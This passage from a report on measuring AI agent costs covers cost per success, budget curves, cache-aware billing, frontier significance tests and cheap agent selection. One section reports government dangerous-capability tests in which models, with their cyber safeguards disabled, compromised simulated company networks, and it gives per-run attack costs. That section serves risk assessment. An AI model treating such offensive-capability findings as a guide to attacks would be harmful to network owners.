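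A cost-per-success figure should always appear beside the cost and success rate used to calculate it, so that readers can check it. *Efficient Agents* lists GPT-4.1 at $0.98 per success, but the $0.705 cost and 53.3% accuracy in the same row give $1.32. Elsewhere the paper lists a cost of $0.521 for what appears to be the same configuration, which does give $0.98.

### Success at fixed budgets

On a cost-accuracy chart, an agent's point shows only how much it happened to spend. In a fixed-budget comparison, evaluators set a spending limit per task and count the tasks that each agent solves within it. Repeating this at several limits gives a curve for each agent, and the curves can cross, as in this invented example:

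| Limit per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $3 | 46% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 70% |

Agent A might try the most obvious solution immediately, while agent B explores the problem first. With a limit of $1 per task, A solves twice as many tasks as B. With a limit of $10, B leads by 22 percentage points. A benchmark with a single limit would show only one of these results. The full curve of accuracy against budget would show a buyer with $3 to spend per task that the two agents are equally accurate at that price, and that B has more to gain from a larger budget.

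Evaluators can get results for several limits from one set of runs, but only if the agent doesn't change its behaviour in response to the limit. They run each agent once at the highest limit, record how much it had spent when it reached the solution, and work out which tasks it would have solved with less. An agent that can see its remaining budget may stop exploring and submit what it has when only $1 is left, in which case each limit needs its own runs.

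Erol and colleagues object that fixed budgets tie the conclusions to particular constraints. Reporting results at several budgets reduces this problem, but evaluators still have to choose a unit. The same token budget is not equivalent across models, and a fixed dollar budget allows more work after a price cut.

How much of the curve to report depends on its shape. *Efficient Agents* varied the step limit of an agent using GPT-4.1. Raising the limit from four steps to eight roughly doubled token use and increased accuracy from 41.8% to 52.7%. Raising it from eight to twelve increased token use by another 42% but accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. A note from METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, suggests a general rule. If extra spending hardly changes the score, the raw score is enough, provided that the agent had a reasonable budget. If it raises the score a lot, the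 metric has to take spending into account.

### Budgets in tests of dangerous capabilities

A buyer wants to know what an agent can do for a sensible price. Someone who tests whether a model could attack a computer network also needs to know what it could do for a determined user with plenty of money, because a test with a low budget could make a dangerous model look harmless.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, carries out such tests. Its March 2026 study with the company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in this area. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published later that year, extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, AISI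 treats that score as a lower bound on the model's ability and recommends publishing the whole curve.

In AISI's collection of short cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of the tasks required budgets of 10 million tokens or more to solve, and some took up to 50 million. On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

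A fixed token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for risk. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own. The tokens needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

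A low token budget can lead to underestimates of both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, this horizon was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

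AISI published a curve of this kind in April 2026 for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI plotted the average number of steps completed against total tokens, up to 100 million, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in three of ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

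At $2 per million input tokens and without caching, a run that used 50 million tokens would cost $100, and ten such runs on each of the 78 cybersecurity tasks would cost $78,000. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget needs to be by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. It is also developing ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

The cost of a successful run also matters for risk, because it affects how many people could afford to repeat it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of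 its runs, the fastest in about five hours.

The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An attack on a real company could cost more or fail, because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, a success rate of 100% would not show whether each run cost $168 or $168,000, and most people could not afford the attack at the higher price.

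## Whether cost figures and frontiers can be trusted

The comparisons so far have mostly used reported costs and success rates without checking them. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) checked both for HAL in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, using the logs that Kapoor and colleagues publish. They extracted 58,197 records, each covering one agent's attempt at one task, and recalculated the costs of the attempts. Their main results come from 262 runs on the seven benchmarks with complete enough records.

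### Recalculating the cost of a run

The recalculation gives each kind of token its own price:

cost = (*I* − *R* − *W*) × input price + *R* × cache-read price + *W* × cache-write price + *O* × output price

Here *I* is the number of input tokens, *R* the number the provider read from the cache, *W* the number it wrote to the cache, and *O* the number of output tokens. Subtracting *R* and *W* from *I* leaves the fresh input, which never entered the cache. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) divides costs into the same four parts.

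Token prices differ so much by type that a small accounting mistake can change the total severalfold. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) gives January 2026 prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of $3 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.30 for cache reads, $3.75 for cache writes and $15 for output. At those prices, a run with a million input tokens (900,000 cache reads, 80,000 cache writes and 20,000 fresh) and 10,000 output tokens costs $0.78. A program that ignored caching would report $3.15. One that charged the full million as fresh input and then added the cached tokens again would report $3.72.

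For most HAL runs, the published cost was about right. Across 333 runs, the median ratio of published to recalculated cost was 1.00. Part of that agreement is circular, because Srinivasan and Menzies inferred many of the prices from HAL's own records. About one run in twenty was off by a factor of five or more. In the worst case, a run on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the published cost was $489.29, 11.7 times the recalculated $41.76. HAL appears from the logs to have counted cached tokens twice in this run and in another, which was listed at $1,789.67 instead of $180.13.

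Old prices caused other discrepancies. For 16 runs with OpenAI's o3, HAL used the original prices of $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, five times the later prices. Anyone comparing those runs with newer ones would have mistaken a price cut for a difference in efficiency.

Kapoor and colleagues warned that their costs for the SWE-Agent scaffold ignored cache discounts. Calculating every agent's cost at list price, as Banerjee and colleagues did for CRM-Agent-Bench, treats all agents alike, but the result can be far from the actual bill. The experiments in *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of long-lived agents, cost about $3,550 at list price and $1,730 after cache discounts.

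The four-part formula isn't perfect either. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared it with the provider's actual bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code. The formula came within about 1% of the bill for a typical run but left 8.7% of the total amount billed unexplained, so the errors must have been much larger on some runs. Nobody has published such a comparison for HAL, and 42 of its runs have no recoverable token records. Separate token counts let others correct accounting mistakes, but only a comparison with invoices would show how far off the formula is.

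### When a cache discount reverses the result

Correct accounting matters most for methods that try to save money by shortening an agent's history. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on 201 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest, rolling masking, keeps the ten most recent tool outputs and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The table shows how each method changed the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B, compared with leaving the history unchanged.

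| Method | Cached tokens at a tenth of the input price | No cache discount |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling masking | +116% | −19% |
| Masking old outputs in batches | +5% | −22% |
| Masking only when a break-even rule allows it | +3% | −26% |
| Summarizing the history | +22% | −14% |
| Pruning by extra model calls, as in AgentDiet | +36% | +4% |

With a second model, Qwen3-Coder, rolling masking cut cost by 25% without a discount but raised it by 87% with one. A paper that reported only total tokens would have recommended rolling masking, which roughly doubles the bill at typical prices.

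The reason is that a cache works only up to the first change in the prompt. Suppose that an agent deletes an old tool output of *B* tokens, that *S* tokens of later text follow it, and that a cached token costs a fraction *c* of a fresh one. Each later request no longer includes the deleted text, which saves *cB*. But the provider has to process the *S* tokens afresh once, which costs an extra (1 − *c*)*S*. If the agent will make *R* more requests, deleting pays only when

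*RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*.

Yang and colleagues give an example with *B* = 1,000, *S* = 5,000 and *c* = 0.1. In units of the price of one fresh token, the deletion costs 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 upfront and saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 per request, so it breaks even after 45 further requests. If *c* is 0.025, the lowest ratio in the price lists they cite, breaking even takes 195. Without a discount, deletion has no upfront cost, so it always saves money. Rolling masking does badly because it changes the prompt at every turn and incurs the upfront cost each time.

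The break-even rule assumes that masking doesn't change what the agent does next. In the SWE-agent scaffold, calculations that held the agent's actions fixed predicted that masking in batches or by the break-even rule would save 14–22%. When the researchers ran the agent with the break-even rule, it cost 9.6% more than with no masking. The average run grew from 92 steps to 116 because the agent did extra work to make up for the information it had lost. Savings calculated from old transcripts therefore need to be confirmed with new runs.

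These were open models run on the researchers' own servers, with prices applied afterwards, but Weinberger and Hozez found a similar effect in real bills. Their most aggressive compression method cut the tool output that reached the model by 38.4%, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool outputs made up only about 3% of the cost in their tests, so compressing them could save little. Their runs averaged only about 4.5 turns, so that share is probably higher in long coding sessions.

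Caching can also distort a comparison of two versions of an agent. If the versions run side by side and their prompts begin the same way, one can read text that the other has just cached, and so look cheaper than it would alone. Yang and colleagues tested whether giving agents relevant code at the start reduces cost. The extra code appeared to raise the cost by 8%. The increase was 36% after they excluded cache reads that a run couldn't have produced by itself, and 29% when they ran each version alone on a fresh server.

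### How many steps along the frontier are real

On a small benchmark, the apparent gain in accuracy from one agent on a frontier to the next more expensive one may be luck. Srinivasan and Menzies checked each step along the frontier with McNemar's exact test, which compares two agents on the same tasks. The test counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. If the agents were equally likely to succeed, which one solved each of these tasks would be like a coin toss.

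Suppose the agents get different results on *m* tasks and the same agent wins every time. The probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six, so at least six are needed to get below the usual 5% threshold. On a benchmark with *n* tasks, the test therefore can't detect a gap smaller than 6/*n*, or 12.5 percentage points for the 48 tasks that the researchers used from SWE-bench Verified Mini.

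Real agents usually each solve some tasks the other fails, so the gap has to be larger. The researchers also tightened the significance threshold to account for the number of pairs they tested. The table lists the 6/*n* minimum, the true gap that would give an 80% chance of a significant result at the original threshold, and the number of frontier steps that remained unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Minimum gap (points) | Gap for 80% chance (points) | Unresolved steps |
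|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 3 of 4 |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0 of 4 |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 2 of 2 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 7 of 8 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 7 of 9 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 6 of 6 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 2 of 2 |

In total, 27 of 35 steps were unresolved. On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of agents could have passed the test. The data supported every step on only one benchmark, USACO, a set of programming competition problems with by far the most tasks.

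On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the most accurate run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a run that cost $34.16. Even this gap, which is seven tasks, does not establish that the more expensive agent is more accurate. If it had solved ten tasks that the cheaper agent failed, and failed three that the cheaper agent solved, a paired significance test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

An unresolved difference doesn't mean the agents are equally good. Only 4.8% of the pairs on this benchmark had a 90% confidence interval for the difference that lay entirely within 10 points of zero. For most of the others, a difference large enough to matter remained possible.

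Even when the difference between two agents is unresolved, a buyer can have good reason to choose the more expensive one. As measured, the leader costs an extra $136.62 and solves seven more issues, or about $20 per additional issue. A team that values a solved issue at $200 has reason to pay that, because the best available estimate is still that the leader solves more. That estimate of its lead is probably somewhat too high, though, since the best score among 34 runs is likely to be partly due to luck. The sensible next step is to test both agents on more tasks.

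Detecting a small gap between two agents takes many tasks. By a standard approximation, if the agents disagree on 20% of tasks and the true gap is five points, an evaluator needs about 600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Cost is the main obstacle to larger evaluations. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues estimated that one run of SWE-agent on the full SWE-bench, with over 2,000 tasks and a limit of $4 per task, could cost more than $8,000. Cost is also why they relied on single runs for most of HAL. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, whose original papers gave scores without confidence intervals.

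Running only part of a benchmark may cut costs, but the share needed varies widely between benchmarks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used past results to find how much of a benchmark is needed to compare pairs of agents. The verdicts had to match the full benchmark's in at least 95% of cases, with no more than a quarter of comparisons left undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench needed 25% and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. These percentages are based on agreement with the full benchmark, which may itself be too small to identify the better agent. Huang recommends that evaluators who run part of a benchmark report how large a lead must be to count, how they selected the tasks and how many comparisons may remain undecided.

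Differences in cost need similar checks because token use varies between runs of the same agent. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by running its unmodified agents three times, and called a change in cost robust only if it was too large to be likely by chance. HAL's data allow few such checks because they contain only four groups of repeated runs.

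### Whether benchmark costs predict a buyer's costs

Even an accurate benchmark cost can be a poor forecast of what a buyer will spend, partly because of which tasks were tested. Tasks that almost every agent solves or fails do little to rank agents, so an evaluator with limited money may prefer tasks of medium difficulty. But on SWE-bench Verified Mini, the hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, while the medium ones cost $2.59. Srinivasan and Menzies found that testing only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% underestimated the cost of the whole benchmark by 20.4%. A company with a backlog of real issues would spend the most per attempt on the hard ones, which agents would also be most likely to fail.

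This figure comes from a simulation in which the evaluator knew every task's pass rate in advance. A more practical version, which first estimated difficulty from a random sample and used other tasks when it ran out of medium-difficulty ones, underestimated cost by only 2.7%. The bias is also easy to correct by estimating cost from a separate random sample of tasks, which reduced the error on SWE-bench Verified Mini to 0.6%.

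A benchmark can also use an agent differently from how people will eventually use it. NovelQA, for example, asks all its questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that asking the roughly 2,300 questions one at a time, with the whole novel in each prompt, would cost about $2,590, compared with $52.80 for retrieval. If the provider cached each novel and charged a tenth of the normal price to reread it, the total would be about $350, still nearly seven times the cost of retrieval. Users would get that price only if they asked their questions before the cache expired.

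The recalculated HAL costs cover only model tokens. They leave out hosting, external tools and human review, and review may be the largest omission. Per task, the $34.16 run cost $0.71 and the $170.78 run cost $3.56. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each result, the totals rise to $10.71 and $13.56. The more expensive agent then costs 27% more instead of five times as much, and its higher accuracy could easily justify the extra cost.

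Human help also affects accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that agent benchmarks usually allow none, although real users correct agents and give them hints. They cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. A company can find out what an agent will cost only by trying it on the company's own work and recording the bills, review time and results.

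### Choosing an agent on a small evaluation budget

Such a trial also costs money, especially with many candidates. Testing all 34 runs on all 48 tasks of SWE-bench Verified Mini would cost $5,399.89 at the recalculated prices. Srinivasan and Menzies used HAL's records to simulate cheaper ways of choosing a candidate, and successive halving was usually the best. In this method, the evaluator sets the same spending target for every candidate, tests each on as many tasks as that amount covers, and drops the less accurate half. The evaluator then divides money among the remaining candidates and repeats the process.

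The researchers set several limits on what the chosen agent could cost to use. They counted a choice as good if the agent was within the limit and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best agent within the limit. Successive halving led to a good choice 80% of the time after spending $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. Testing every candidate on randomly chosen tasks cost $755.98 to reach the same rate. If the evaluation led a team to choose the $34.16 run over the $170.78 one, the team would save $2.85 per issue and recover the $353.62 after about 125 issues, though it might also solve fewer of them.

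The definition of a good choice is lenient when a benchmark's results don't clearly separate the agents. On SciCode, where every comparison was unresolved, any affordable agent counted as a good choice. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, even with 25% of the full budget, successive halving found the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average 1.4 points less accurate than that agent. With a very small budget, successive halving can also eliminate an expensive agent before testing it on any task.

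The 6.55% figure also assumes that evaluators know what each attempt will cost before paying for it, which in practice they don't. Without that knowledge, and with any failure to recommend an agent counted as a bad choice, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks. With advance knowledge, it had been cheapest on six and tied on the seventh. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, with a budget of 10% of the full cost, or about $540, it overspent in every simulation, but only by $3.04 on average. Methods that have to finish each run of the full benchmark overspent by more, because they can't stop partway when an agent turns out to be expensive.
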